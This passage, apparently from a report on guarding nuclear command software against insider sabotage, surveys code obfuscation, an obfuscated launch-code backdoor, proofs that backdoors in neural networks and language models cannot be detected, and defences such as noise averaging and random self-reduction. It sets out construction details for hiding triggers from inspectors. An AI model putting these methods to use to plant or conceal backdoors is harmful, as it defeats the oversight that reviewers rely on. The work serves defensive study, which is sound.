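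Adam Wick, a scientist at Galois, which makes proof tools, argues in *Formal Methods for NC3 Systems* (2020) for using such methods in nuclear command systems. He divides the work into a proof that the design meets its goals and a proof that the code follows the design. Galois and Amazon proved parts of Amazon's cloud storage software correct in this way, and they repeat the proofs after every change. Repeating the proofs would help against an insider who adds a hidden function to a finished program, because the proof should then fail.

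The proof would fail only if the specification limits what the program may do. A proof that the controller launches after a valid code and a turn of the keys would still succeed with the backdoor in place. The Amazon proofs also assume that the hardware model is right and that nobody has tampered with the software, so reviewers would still need the rebuild and the compiler checks. In 2020 Wick thought that complete proofs for complex systems were some way off. He asked designers to start by writing specifications that a computer can run.

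### The virtual black box

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it computes the same thing but nobody can understand how it works. Programmers have long done this with meaningless names and needless steps, which a patient analyst can often undo. Cryptographers wanted to know whether any method of obfuscation could be proven secure.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper they first presented in 2001, defined the ideal. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a new program O(P) that computes the same function and is not unreasonably larger or slower. O(P) must also be a "virtual black box", so that anything an inspector can efficiently work out from its text, a tester could work out just by running P. For yes-or-no questions, the condition is that for every efficient inspector A there is an efficient tester S such that

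|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ ε

Here A has the obfuscated text, while S can only run P on inputs. ε must be negligible, meaning that as programs get longer, it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in their length. White-box inspection of such a program would be no better than black-box inspection.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their argument starts with two programs, C and D, and two long secret numbers, α and β:

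- C returns β if its input is α, and zero for any other input.
- D takes a program as its input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β.

A tester who can only try inputs will almost certainly never try α, so they can't tell C from a program that always returns zero. An inspector who has the text of both programs can run D with C as its input. D returns 1 no matter how thoroughly someone has obfuscated the two programs, because the obfuscated C still turns α into β. The researchers then combined C and D into one program with a switch that selects between them.

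The proof for circuits took more work because a circuit accepts only inputs of a fixed length, and the obfuscated C might be too long for D. The researchers therefore built a version of D that helps the inspector evaluate C one gate at a time on encrypted values. In the final construction, an inspector can recover the complete original from any circuit that computes the same function, even if the obfuscator had unlimited computing time. An inspector who only ran the circuit could not recover the original with any practical amount of testing.

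This is little comfort to a reviewer with a different program. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and it gives away its secret only because it includes D, a part that recognizes C and that no saboteur would include. The result shows that a saboteur has no method of hiding secrets that works on every program, much as Rice's theorem shows that a reviewer has no method of checking that works on every program. A reviewer may still fail on a particular program. Barak and colleagues cite earlier work on hiding functions that return 1 for exactly one input, and a comparison with a secret launch code is a function of this kind.

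### Making two programs indistinguishable

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. Take any two programs P₁ and P₂ that have the same size and give the same output for every input. After obfuscation, no efficient inspector should be able to tell which of them they are looking at:

|Pr[A(O(P₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(P₂)) = 1]| ≤ ε

This is easy with unlimited time. The obfuscator goes through all programs of that size in alphabetical order and outputs the first that computes the same function. Obfuscating P₁ or P₂ then gives the same program, so the output doesn't reveal which one was used. Achieving the same effect in a reasonable time is hard, and Barak and colleagues saw only very slight hope of it.

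Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that it is possible for all circuits of reasonable size if four assumptions hold:

- Certain pairs of mathematical groups have a property called SXDH. Roughly, someone who knows g^a and g^b can't tell g^(ab) from a random element.
- Nobody can efficiently solve a large system of linear equations after small random errors have crept into all the answers (learning with errors, or LWE).
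- The same is true when most answers are exact but a small random share are completely wrong (learning parity with noise, or LPN).
- Some function stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

All four assumptions must hold even against attackers with much more computing time than cryptographers usually allow. Researchers had studied them for other purposes and failed to break them, which is good evidence that they hold but not proof. A large quantum computer would break SXDH.

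More recent work relies on weaker assumptions. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 construction no longer needs the stretching function. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to obfuscate programs with inputs of any length without assuming security against those unusually powerful attackers. The method works for pairs of programs whose equivalence has a proof in a particular logical system.

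Constructions that aim to resist quantum computers are less settled. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) relies on two variants of LWE, evasive LWE and a new one that the paper introduces. Other researchers published attacks on some uses of evasive LWE in 2025. In a talk also titled *Diamond iO*, Suegami (2025) argued that changes to the design would prevent these attacks.

### Hiding a trigger from someone who can read everything

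Indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't hide a backdoor directly, because a program with a backdoor behaves differently from an honest one when the trigger arrives. But a saboteur can get around this with a pseudorandom generator G. It turns a 128-bit input into a 256-bit output that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the input. Consider three programs that check 128-bit launch codes, all padded to the same size:

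| Program | What it accepts |
|---|---|
| Honest | The valid code |
| Dud | The valid code, or any code for which G(code) = y, where y is 256 random bits |
| Backdoored | The same as Dud, except that the saboteur picks a secret code s and sets y = G(s) |

Honest and Dud almost certainly behave identically. G has at most 2^128 different outputs and y has 2^256 possible values, so the chance that even one code satisfies Dud's extra condition is at most one in 2^128. After obfuscation, no efficient inspector can tell the two programs apart.

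Dud and Backdoored have the same text except for the value of y, which is random in Dud and an output of G in Backdoored. If an inspector could tell their obfuscated versions apart, the same method would distinguish G's outputs from random numbers, which nobody can do if G is secure. It follows that nobody can efficiently tell the obfuscated Backdoored from the obfuscated Honest either, and an inspector who has every instruction and runs the program as often as they like will still do hardly better than guessing.

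Barak and colleagues had suggested a similar method for watermarking software, which helps sellers identify copies. A seller could change a program's output for one random input and then use an obfuscator to hide the change. A saboteur would do the same, but would make the changed output "accept".

The proof compares one obfuscated program with another. It does not show how a saboteur could make an obfuscated program look like ordinary source code, and a reviewer who expected readable code would notice the difference immediately.

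### What obfuscation costs now

Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) described simple calculations that would take days and need enormous blocks of code. Machina iO, a research team at the Ethereum Foundation, has since built a partial version of Diamond iO. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, from the Zero Knowledge podcast's newsletter, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can still take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a tester could try them all by hand.

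Even this version lacked the full protection of the proof. In 2025 Suegami said that it encrypted a built-in key instead of the whole circuit, and that its settings might provide less security than assumed. *MachinaIO*, the project plan by Sora and Enrico, explains that some settings would have to grow in proportion to 2^L, for a program with L input bits, to match the proof. The team decided to ignore this until it had a product to release. Following the proof would be infeasible for the 128-bit codes in the example above.

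In June 2026, Suegami and colleagues still described obfuscation as far from practical, although they estimated that their method made one very slow step at least 2^118 times faster. The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, scheduled the first obfuscation of a program with 64 or more input bits for the third quarter of 2026.

Obfuscation has less overhead in some special cases. Muraleedharan and colleagues describe a 2025 method in which the size of the obfuscated program depends only on the part that has to stay secret. This would suit a saboteur with one short test to hide, but they left their own signature scheme unobfuscated because the overhead was too large. Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *HardCODE*, reduced the overhead to a practical level by storing a secret key in tamper-proof hardware, but they demonstrated this only on a small benchmark circuit. A saboteur who used their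 method would also have to get the hardware into the weapon.

For now, a launch-code checker with provable obfuscation would be far too large to pass as normal weapon software. Reviewers shouldn't rely on this, because the overhead may fall greatly during a weapon's decades in service. A saboteur could also use ordinary obfuscation, which adds little overhead and may be good enough to defeat a review team with a deadline.

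### Refusing code that nobody can read

The better protection is to refuse obfuscated source code altogether, as the Air Force's rule on intelligible source allows. Reviewers then don't have to find the trigger or even decide whether there is one. The rule is only a small burden on an honest developer, who can normally hand over the readable version written before the code was obfuscated.

A developer can have honest reasons to obfuscate a finished program, such as making it harder for an enemy to study captured equipment. Reviewers could read the original source and then run the obfuscator themselves as part of the independent rebuild. Obfuscators usually make random choices, so the developer would have to record those choices for the reviewers' result to match the developer's. Reviewers would also have to scrutinize the obfuscator as they would a compiler.

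Reviewers should apply the rule to data as well as instructions. Encryption programs often contain long tables of numbers that look random, and the xz attacker hid object code in a test file. Reviewers can ask for the formula that produced a table and recalculate the numbers. If the developer can't supply a formula, reviewers can reject the table. The rule doesn't expose a hidden function in code that looks ordinary, but it does stop a saboteur from using the constructions in these proofs.

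A neural network's weights are also a long table of numbers, and nobody can read those of a large network even if everyone involved was honest. A network made of layers like those described earlier always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply and a checker could in principle try every input. But such a network can imitate any circuit, because max(0, A + B − 1) computes "A and B" and max(0, 1 − A) computes "not A". Finding out whether some input makes a network give consent is therefore at least as hard as finding this out for a circuit. A saboteur could also convert an obfuscated circuit into weights, and cryptographers have used obfuscation to prove that some backdoors in networks are undetectable.

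Illegible code is at least a warning sign. Suppose that one program in 1,000 contains sabotage, and that half of sabotaged programs are obfuscated, compared with 1% of honest ones. About one in 21 obfuscated programs would then contain sabotage, almost fifty times the rate among all programs. Finding that a large neural network's weights are unreadable would not change the estimated risk of sabotage, because the weights of honest networks are unreadable too. Reviewers also could not get a readable version of the network from its developer, because even an honest developer would not have one.

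## Proofs that some backdoors in networks cannot be detected

Nobody can interpret the weights of a neural network, even one that hasn't been sabotaged, so reviewers need another way to tell whether a network has been sabotaged. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for certain kinds of network, no practical method can do this, provided that some well-studied cryptographic assumptions hold.

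In one example, a bank hires a company to train a network for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate network but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out how to alter any application slightly so that the network approves it. A network that helped to check launch consent would give its trainer the same opportunity.

### A game between a trainer and a tester

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first, Backdoor, trains a network and produces a key. The second, Activate, takes an input and the key, and returns a slightly altered input for which the network gives the opposite answer. Someone with the key can turn almost any input into a trigger, whereas the launch-code checker had only one trigger.

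They define detection by comparison with an honest training procedure, Train. In effect, a referee tosses a coin, runs either Train or Backdoor depending on the result, and hands the finished network to a tester, who has to guess which procedure produced it. The tester knows how both procedures work, but not how the coin fell or what the key is. The tester's advantage is

advantage = |Pr[answers "backdoored" if it is] − Pr[answers "backdoored" if it is not]|

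A tester who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. An advantage of 0.1 means being right 55% of the time. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester's advantage is negligible, in the same sense as for obfuscation. In the black-box version of the game, the tester can only run the network, and in the white-box version, the tester gets all the weights.

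To go undetected in this game, a sabotaged network must be about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise the tester could tell the two apart by measuring accuracy. The result also depends on the choice of Train, because a reviewer can reject a network without playing the game if no honest developer would have trained it that way.

### A backdoor that needs a valid signature

The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only someone with the secret signing key can produce a signature, but anyone with the matching verification key can check it.

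The trainer treats every input as a possible signed message with three parts: a message w, a single bit y, and a string σ as long as a signature. If h is the honest network, which answers +1 or −1, the sabotaged network is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y, if σ is a valid signature on (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

Someone with the signing key can choose the answer by setting y to 0 for +1 or 1 for −1, then signing w and y together and putting the signature in place of σ. One common type of signature is 512 bits long, so if the input were a photograph, setting y and the signature would change the last binary digit of at most 513 pixels, which nobody would see.

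Suppose a tester finds an input for which the honest and sabotaged networks give different answers. According to the formula, that input must contain a valid signature, so the tester, who lacks the signing key, has forged one. If forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding such an input, and a tester who can only run the network will get the same answers from both versions. Secure signatures require only that one-way functions exist, which is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography.

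Reading the weights does not help the tester find a trigger either, because the verification key they contain can be used only to check signatures. By contrast, anyone who read the secret constant in the launch-code checker could have used it.

But an inspector can see that something is wrong without being able to trigger the backdoor. The sabotaged network contains a complete signature checker next to the original network, and a switch that chooses between their outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide these parts. They also described a four-layer signature checker that might look more like an ordinary trained network, but they could not prove it would fool an inspector. An inspector who found a signature checker inside a network for recognising aircraft would have good reason to reject it.

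This backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. An enemy who intercepted one could send it again, but could not sign a different one. A simpler version in the paper lacks this protection. It divides the input into groups, finds whether each has an odd or even number of positive values, and checks the results against a secret pattern. With 100 groups, an input has a 1 in 2^100 chance of matching by accident, but anyone who read the network could copy the pattern.

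### Random numbers with a hidden pattern

The second construction holds up against an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the developer fills the first layer with random numbers, never adjusts them, and trains only the output weights. The network's answer is the sign of

w₁cos(2πt₁) + w₂cos(2πt₂) + …, where tᵢ = gᵢ·x + bᵢ

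Here x is the input, gᵢ is the list of random weights for unit i, and gᵢ·x means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The offset bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets the output weights w₁, w₂ and so on.

An honest developer draws the numbers in each gᵢ independently from a bell curve. The saboteur first picks a secret key, which is a list as long as the input, and then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·key is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. The saboteur leaves the rest unaltered, including the data, the training program and the way it sets the output weights.

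To trigger the backdoor, the saboteur adds the key to the input. This increases each tᵢ by gᵢ·key. The cosine repeats whenever t increases by a whole number, and it changes sign whenever t increases by a half, so every unit's output changes sign. For three units it might look like this:

| Unit | t | Output | Change in t from the key | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 3.5 | −0.81 |
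| 2 | 0.40 | −0.81 | −1.5 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.95 |

With output weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the total goes from 0.62 to −0.62, which reverses the answer. The same would happen with any other output weights, as long as the total was not too close to zero. The backdoor therefore works even if the developer trains the output weights with a method designed to resist malicious changes to the input.

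Each list gᵢ can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the input. Weights without a backdoor form a round cloud. The sabotaged weights seem to form the same cloud, but viewed from exactly the right direction, they form a stack of thin layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". An inspector can't find this pattern because the layers blur together from almost any other direction, and there are far too many directions to try them all.

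The proof shows that an inspector who could detect the backdoor could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, which is to tell whether a set of lists contains ordinary random numbers or pancakes. Given such a set, we can use the lists as a network's first layer, train the output weights honestly, and give the network to the inspector. The network is exactly what the honest developer would have made if the lists were ordinary, and exactly what the saboteur would have made if they were pancakes. An inspector who can tell these networks apart can therefore tell us which kind of lists we had.

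Other cryptographers had already shown that telling them apart is at least as hard as certain lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two such problems is infeasible in general, even for a quantum computer: estimating the length of the shortest step between grid points, or finding a full set of short steps in independent directions. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions.

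### Which networks the 2022 proofs cover

The white-box proof for cosine units applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights the developer draws at random and then leaves unchanged. The paper also outlines a proof for one other type of network, which has a single layer of random max(0, …) units. That network averages the units' outputs and outputs yes if the average exceeds a threshold.

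In this second type, the saboteur draws weights that vary slightly more than usual along a secret direction involving only a few of the inputs. Adding a multiple of that direction to the input raises the average above the threshold. This can change the output only from no to yes, which is enough for a saboteur who wants a network to give consent.

Spotting the extra variation is called the sparse PCA problem, which is hard if a conjecture about hidden groups is true. Suppose each pair among 10,000 people are friends with probability one half. The largest group who are all friends with each other then normally has about 20 members. The conjecture is that if somebody secretly makes a larger group all friends, no efficient method can detect this while the group is well below 100, the square root of 10,000. The guarantee is weaker than for cosines. The tester's advantage shrinks towards zero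 as the network grows, but Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

Developers of modern networks normally use many layers and adjust all of them during training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether either white-box backdoor would survive this, so their white-box results do not cover ordinary deep image classifiers or language models.

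The proofs also describe what happens as networks grow without limit and give no security level for a network of a particular size. Suppose the input has a million numbers and the saboteur wants the cosine key to change only 100 of them. The guarantee then depends on the difficulty of a lattice problem in about 100 dimensions, far fewer than cryptographers use in practice. An inspector would also have to find which 100 numbers the key changes, but the guarantee doesn't count that difficulty.

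Researchers disagree about how useful the cosine key is. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that it requires far smaller changes to an input than the already small malicious changes that fool ordinary networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, reply that someone without the key can efficiently do better than its owner. If they are right, the proof of undetectability still holds, but the backdoor gives the saboteur nothing that an enemy couldn't get from an honestly trained network of the same type. This would do little to reassure a reviewer, who would have to reject the honestly trained network as well.

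### Networks that honest developers also obfuscate

An obvious way to hide the signature checker from an inspector who has the weights is to obfuscate the network. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues thought that indistinguishability obfuscation guaranteed too little for this. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues got around the problem in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) by assuming that honest companies also obfuscate their networks, to protect trade secrets or private training data.

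The honest company converts its trained network into a circuit of simple logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. The saboteur does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it. The proof uses the same idea as the obfuscated launch-code checker, where an inspector could not tell whether a stored number was random or came from a secret code. Kalavasis and colleagues also require each trigger to carry a valid signature, so that one intercepted trigger does not reveal how to make more.

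This result applies to any training method, but only if the trained network is then obfuscated. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. For language models, it also requires a way to hide a secret message in ordinary-looking text, because text has no final binary digits that can be changed unnoticed. When the input contains the trigger, an entirely different, malicious model can produce the answer.

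Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". Obfuscation is still far too slow for anyone to apply these constructions to a useful network. Reviewers could also refuse obfuscated networks, just as they can refuse obfuscated source code.

In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues aimed for a different property by building cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network used for language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient attacker can make this backdoor activate, even with all the weights, but it is not fully undetectable to someone who inspects the weights. In this respect it resembles the signature backdoor of 2022. A reviewer who searched for a triggering input would not find one, but a reviewer who looked for components that the network doesn't need might find the backdoor.

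### Backdoors added to trained image classifiers

In 2026, two groups tried to bring white-box undetectability to networks used in practice. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, take a trained image classifier and change only its last few layers. They add a faint signal along secret directions and cover it with random noise. They prove that finding the signal is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

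The proof compares the sabotaged network with a copy of the original that has the noise but not the signal, rather than with the original itself. Choudhary and colleagues defend this by proving that, under a condition on how confident the original is, the noisy copy classifies every image exactly as the original does. They argue that a sound detector must therefore approve the copy, and so can't reject the sabotaged network either.

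Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy copy would not arise naturally. This matters for a weapon because reviewers of nuclear software can reject both versions and ask why anyone added noise, whereas a detector for a public website of shared models should not reject harmless networks. If the reviewers had the original, they could also compare the files and see which weights had changed.

Choudhary and colleagues built their backdoor in nine combinations of network and image collection. On one standard collection, it redirected more than 93% of triggered images to the chosen label. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, equivalent to guessing correctly 56% of the time. But the sabotaged networks were between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the clean ones. A reviewer who knew the original's accuracy could notice a drop of that size with a few thousand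 ordinary test images. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about layers that grow without limit, but it shows that the guarantee does not simply carry over to the networks in the experiment.

Eggen and colleagues built a related backdoor but did not prove that it was undetectable. They strengthened a direction that the network had already learned for telling two classes apart, rather than using a random secret one. In 16 tests on two common types of network, the networks gave between 85% and 100% of triggered images the wrong label that the attacker wanted. Some of these triggers worked almost as well on clean networks. In one test, where the goal was to have cars labeled as trucks, the success rate was 91% without the backdoor and 95% with it. But in another, with images of blood cells, it was 0% without the backdoor and 89% with it.

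They conjecture that no practical test can recognise the altered weights, but they assume that the inspector lacks the computing power or the data to train a clean network for comparison. A government reviewing a component of a nuclear weapon could obtain both. The direction is also not random, so an inspector can estimate it, and the 2022 proof does not apply.

### Hiding from a tester with unlimited computing power

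In the constructions so far, the sabotaged weights do contain a pattern, and a tester with unlimited time could find it. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor that would leave even this tester with little to find. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed table of random numbers from a bell curve, which reduces n inputs to a much smaller number m.
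- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences between their inputs by more than a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

The saboteur picks a secret list z in which every entry is 1 or −1, and draws the first layer's weights so that the layer maps z very close to zero. Adding z to any input then barely changes the first layer's output, so the network's output barely changes either. The saboteur does the rest of the training honestly.

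This is hard to detect because honest first layers have such lists too. When n is much larger than m, there are so many possible lists that some almost certainly come out close to zero by chance. A tester with unlimited time could find one in either kind of network, so finding one would not show that the network was sabotaged. The only difference is that the saboteur knows one, which nobody can tell from the weights.

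A small statistical trace remains, because the saboteur is more likely to draw a table that has more of these lists. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the best possible tester has an advantage of roughly √(m/n). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this would be about 0.1 for a network with 100 times as many inputs as first-layer outputs. They also found a quick test that comes close to this limit. It adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights, and the total is slightly too small on average in sabotaged networks. This is weak evidence for a single network, but a reviewer who had hundreds from the same trainer could combine the results.

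None of this requires a cryptographic assumption, but Bogdanov and colleagues need one, again about lattice problems, to prove that nobody else can efficiently find a list that works anywhere near as well as the saboteur's.

The backdoor is less useful to a saboteur than the others because it keeps an output the same instead of reversing it, so it could not by itself turn a refusal into consent. It could matter in a system that compares outputs to check whether two images show the same thing or whether someone has altered a file. In a small demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on pictures of clothing. Its outputs for a picture of an ankle boot and an altered version of it were much closer than its outputs for two different ankle boots.

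### What a saboteur can do through labels alone

All the proofs above assume that the saboteur controls the weights or the random numbers used to make them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an insider who can only label training examples has much less power. Suppose this insider wants to teach the network a secret rule for deciding which inputs are triggers.

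If the training succeeds, the network has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples can run the same training and get a network that follows the rule about as well. If no efficient method can learn the rule, as would be the case with a cryptographic rule, the insider's training fails too. The insider therefore can't use labels to install a working rule that such a defender couldn't reconstruct.

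Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as they got more examples. Neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard.

The result covers reconstructing a rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs correctly labeled examples of triggers. Investigators might have some after a series of attacks on a public chatbot, but probably only the saboteur would have any for a dormant backdoor in a weapon. Reviewers could therefore miss a backdoor that came from labels, even though no cryptography protected it.

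Still, the result is useful for deciding whom to watch. To use one of the constructions with a proof, an insider needs access to the random numbers, the weights, or the programs that produce them. Two-person control can cover all of these, but the second person must make sure that the random numbers are really random, because checking that the trainer used the right program and data would not expose the cosine backdoor.

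### How strong the guarantees are

The constructions differ in what they assume and in whether anyone has built them:

| Construction | Networks covered | Whom it defeats | Main assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Efficient testers who can only run the network | One-way functions exist | Proved |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosines | One layer of fixed random cosine units | Efficient inspectors with the weights and data | Lattice problems are hard | Proved |
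| Goldwasser and colleagues, max(0, …) units | One layer of fixed random units, then a threshold | The same, with a weaker guarantee | Hidden groups of friends are hard to detect | Proof outlined |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if honest developers obfuscate theirs | Efficient inspectors with the weights | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Proved |
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformers | Anyone trying to trigger it without the secret | Cryptographic functions are secure | Built, but not fully undetectable |
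| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | Efficient inspectors with the weights | Sparse PCA is hard | Proved and built |
| Eggen and colleagues | Two common types of image classifier | Inspectors who can't train a clean network | No practical test exists | Built, with a conjecture instead of a proof |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All inspectors, apart from a small advantage | None for hiding it, lattice problems for keeping it exclusive | Proved, with a small demonstration |

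Apart from the result of Bogdanov and colleagues, the proofs of undetectability assume that certain well-studied problems are hard, which nobody has proved. If somebody found a fast method for lattice problems, inspectors could search stored copies of old networks for the pancakes.

An inspector who learns the secret also has a much easier task. With the cosine backdoor, the inspector can find the key by subtracting a single original input from its triggered version, then check any network from the same supplier for that key almost immediately. An informer or a saboteur's notes could also reveal the secret. The signature backdoor is better protected, since triggered inputs do not reveal the signing key.

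Saboteurs may also use cruder methods that leave traces. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that backdoors planted through poisoned training data would often be detectable, because existing statistical methods can find unusual patterns that such data leave in a network. Testing can still be worthwhile even though one construction provably escapes every efficient test, because the proof gives no reason to think that most saboteurs would use that construction.

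The proofs rule out any test that approves honest networks of the types they cover and reliably rejects sabotaged ones. Suppose an honest training method produced networks that no small change to an input could fool. A saboteur with an undetectable backdoor for that method could make networks that looked the same, but in which a small change to any input could reverse the answer. A test that never approved a vulnerable network would have to reject almost all the honest ones too.

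This is a serious problem for a company that depends on buying such networks. The Air Force could refuse the whole type, but it would lose whatever the network would have contributed. Choosing an ordinary deep network instead would not solve the problem, because the lack of a proof that a backdoor can be hidden in one is not evidence that inspectors would find it.

Suppose that one network in 1,000 is sabotaged, that half the saboteurs use an undetectable method, and that a detector catches all the others and raises no false alarms. A network that passes has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing a backdoor. No detector could reduce that figure, so reviewers who found it too high would have to change how the network was trained or limit what it could do.

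## Proofs about defences that do not need to find the backdoor

Reviewers can reject a network or limit what it may do, but they can also wrap it in a short program that changes how the weapon uses it, so that a backdoor fails even if nobody has found it. Theorists have proved that this works in some cases. The guaranteed protection depends on who chooses the trigger and how simple the correct answers are.

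### Adding noise to the input

The signature backdoor works only if more than 500 binary digits of the input are exactly right. If the wrapper adds a little random noise to every pixel before passing an image to the network, the signature will almost certainly become invalid, because the saboteur no longer controls the exact image the network receives.

Noise can also spoil the answer for an honest image, so the wrapper runs the network many times with fresh noise and averages the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this method in their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. Suppose the answers lie between −1 and 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, which is roughly its typical size. If the saboteur moves an input by a distance c (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the average answer changes by at most

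3.84c / σ

This holds for any network, however thoroughly someone has sabotaged it. The noise also makes the answers to ordinary inputs less accurate. The average extra error is at most

2Lσ√d

where d is the number of values in the input and L is the most that the correct answer can change per unit of distance. The second formula assumes that ordinary inputs fill some region evenly. Doubling the noise halves the saboteur's influence but doubles the loss of accuracy that the formula allows.

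These formulas guarantee very little against the signature backdoor. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing the last binary digit of 513 pixels moves the image a distance of about 0.09. The wrapper would need a σ of about 0.7 to stop this from shifting the average by more than 0.5. If the correct answers cover the whole range from −1 to 1, the accuracy formula then allows an extra error of at least 2.7, which is more than the largest possible error on that scale, 2.

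The real loss may be much smaller. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments in which several networks stayed accurate under similar averaging. Reviewers can also measure the accuracy of the averaged answers directly, because the limit on the saboteur's influence holds however large the loss is. Running the network 2,000 times is enough to estimate the average to within 0.1, with less than a one in 10,000 chance of a larger error.

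A saboteur who knows σ can compensate by making larger changes to the input. They can also protect the signature with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a message can survive some damage. In the extreme case, the noise needed to stop the backdoor would make the network useless on honest inputs too.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another way for a saboteur to get around the noise. The saboteur can make the network give the wrong answer for one chosen image and every image close to it. These images are such a small share of all possible images that the network's measured accuracy hardly changes, but nearly every noisy copy of the chosen image gets the wrong answer.

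Averaging also gives no protection against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which keeps an output the same when it should change. Their secret list works equally well on noisy images, so the averages stay the same too.

### Querying the network at other inputs

The 2024 paper proposes a wrapper that runs the network on random inputs and uses the results to work out the answer for the input it has received. It never uses the network's own answer to that input, because a saboteur could have corrupted it. The wrapper can use random inputs because an ordinary accuracy test would reveal a network whose answers to most inputs were corrupted. This technique, called random self-reduction, dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists used it to correct programs that were wrong on some inputs.

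Suppose a network takes two sensor readings, a and b, and should output 3a + 2b + 1. A saboteur has made it output 90 when both readings are 0, although the correct answer is 1. When the wrapper receives (0, 0), it picks a random point, then a second point on the straight line that runs from (0, 0) through the first. A linear function rises or falls at a constant rate along any straight line, so two answers are enough to calculate the value at the start of the line. To keep the sums easy, the second point here is always twice as far away as the first, which makes the value at (0, 0) twice the first answer minus the second:

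| Pair | First point | Network's answer | Second point | Network's answer | Estimate for (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 19 | (8, 6) | 37 | 1 |
| 2 | (−3, 4) | 0 | (−6, 8) | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | (4, −3) | 7 | (8, −6) | 50 (should be 13) | −36 |

In the third pair, the second point happened to be another corrupted input. The wrapper takes the median of the three estimates, which is 1. It never ran the network on (0, 0), so whatever the saboteur had put there did not affect the result.

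Each random point, taken by itself, must be a typical input, because the network is only known to be accurate on typical inputs. An older version of the method picks a random input u and adds the network's outputs on u and x − u. This fails here because the saboteur chooses x, and x − u may lie outside the range where anyone has checked the network.

The line method gets less precise as the number of readings grows. In a ball with 100 dimensions, only one point in 2^100 is less than halfway from the centre to the edge. Most points are therefore close to the edge, so the two points on a line are usually near each other and far from the input in question. Small errors in the two answers grow when the wrapper follows the line back to that input.

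Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for n readings, the repaired answer is almost certain to be within a margin δ of the correct linear function if both the network and that function match the real data to within δ/20n on at least 99% of inputs. With 100 readings, the network must be 2,000 times more precise than the repaired answer. The saboteur can still choose where in the margin the answer falls. A refined version also uses some correctly labelled examples. It reduces the growth in error and stops the saboteur from pushing the average answer up or down, as long as the noise in the real data is harmless.

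The method also works for polynomials if it uses more points on each line, but the errors grow much faster. If the correct formula contains squares and products of 100 readings, the constants in the proof require the network to be about four billion times more precise than the repaired answer. Some growth in error is unavoidable in a closely related setting, because two polynomials can be almost equal at nearly every point of the ball and still differ by 1 at its centre. But the example that proves this forces errors to grow by a factor of only about 10 here, so a better method might need much less precision.

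### Rebuilding a yes-or-no rule

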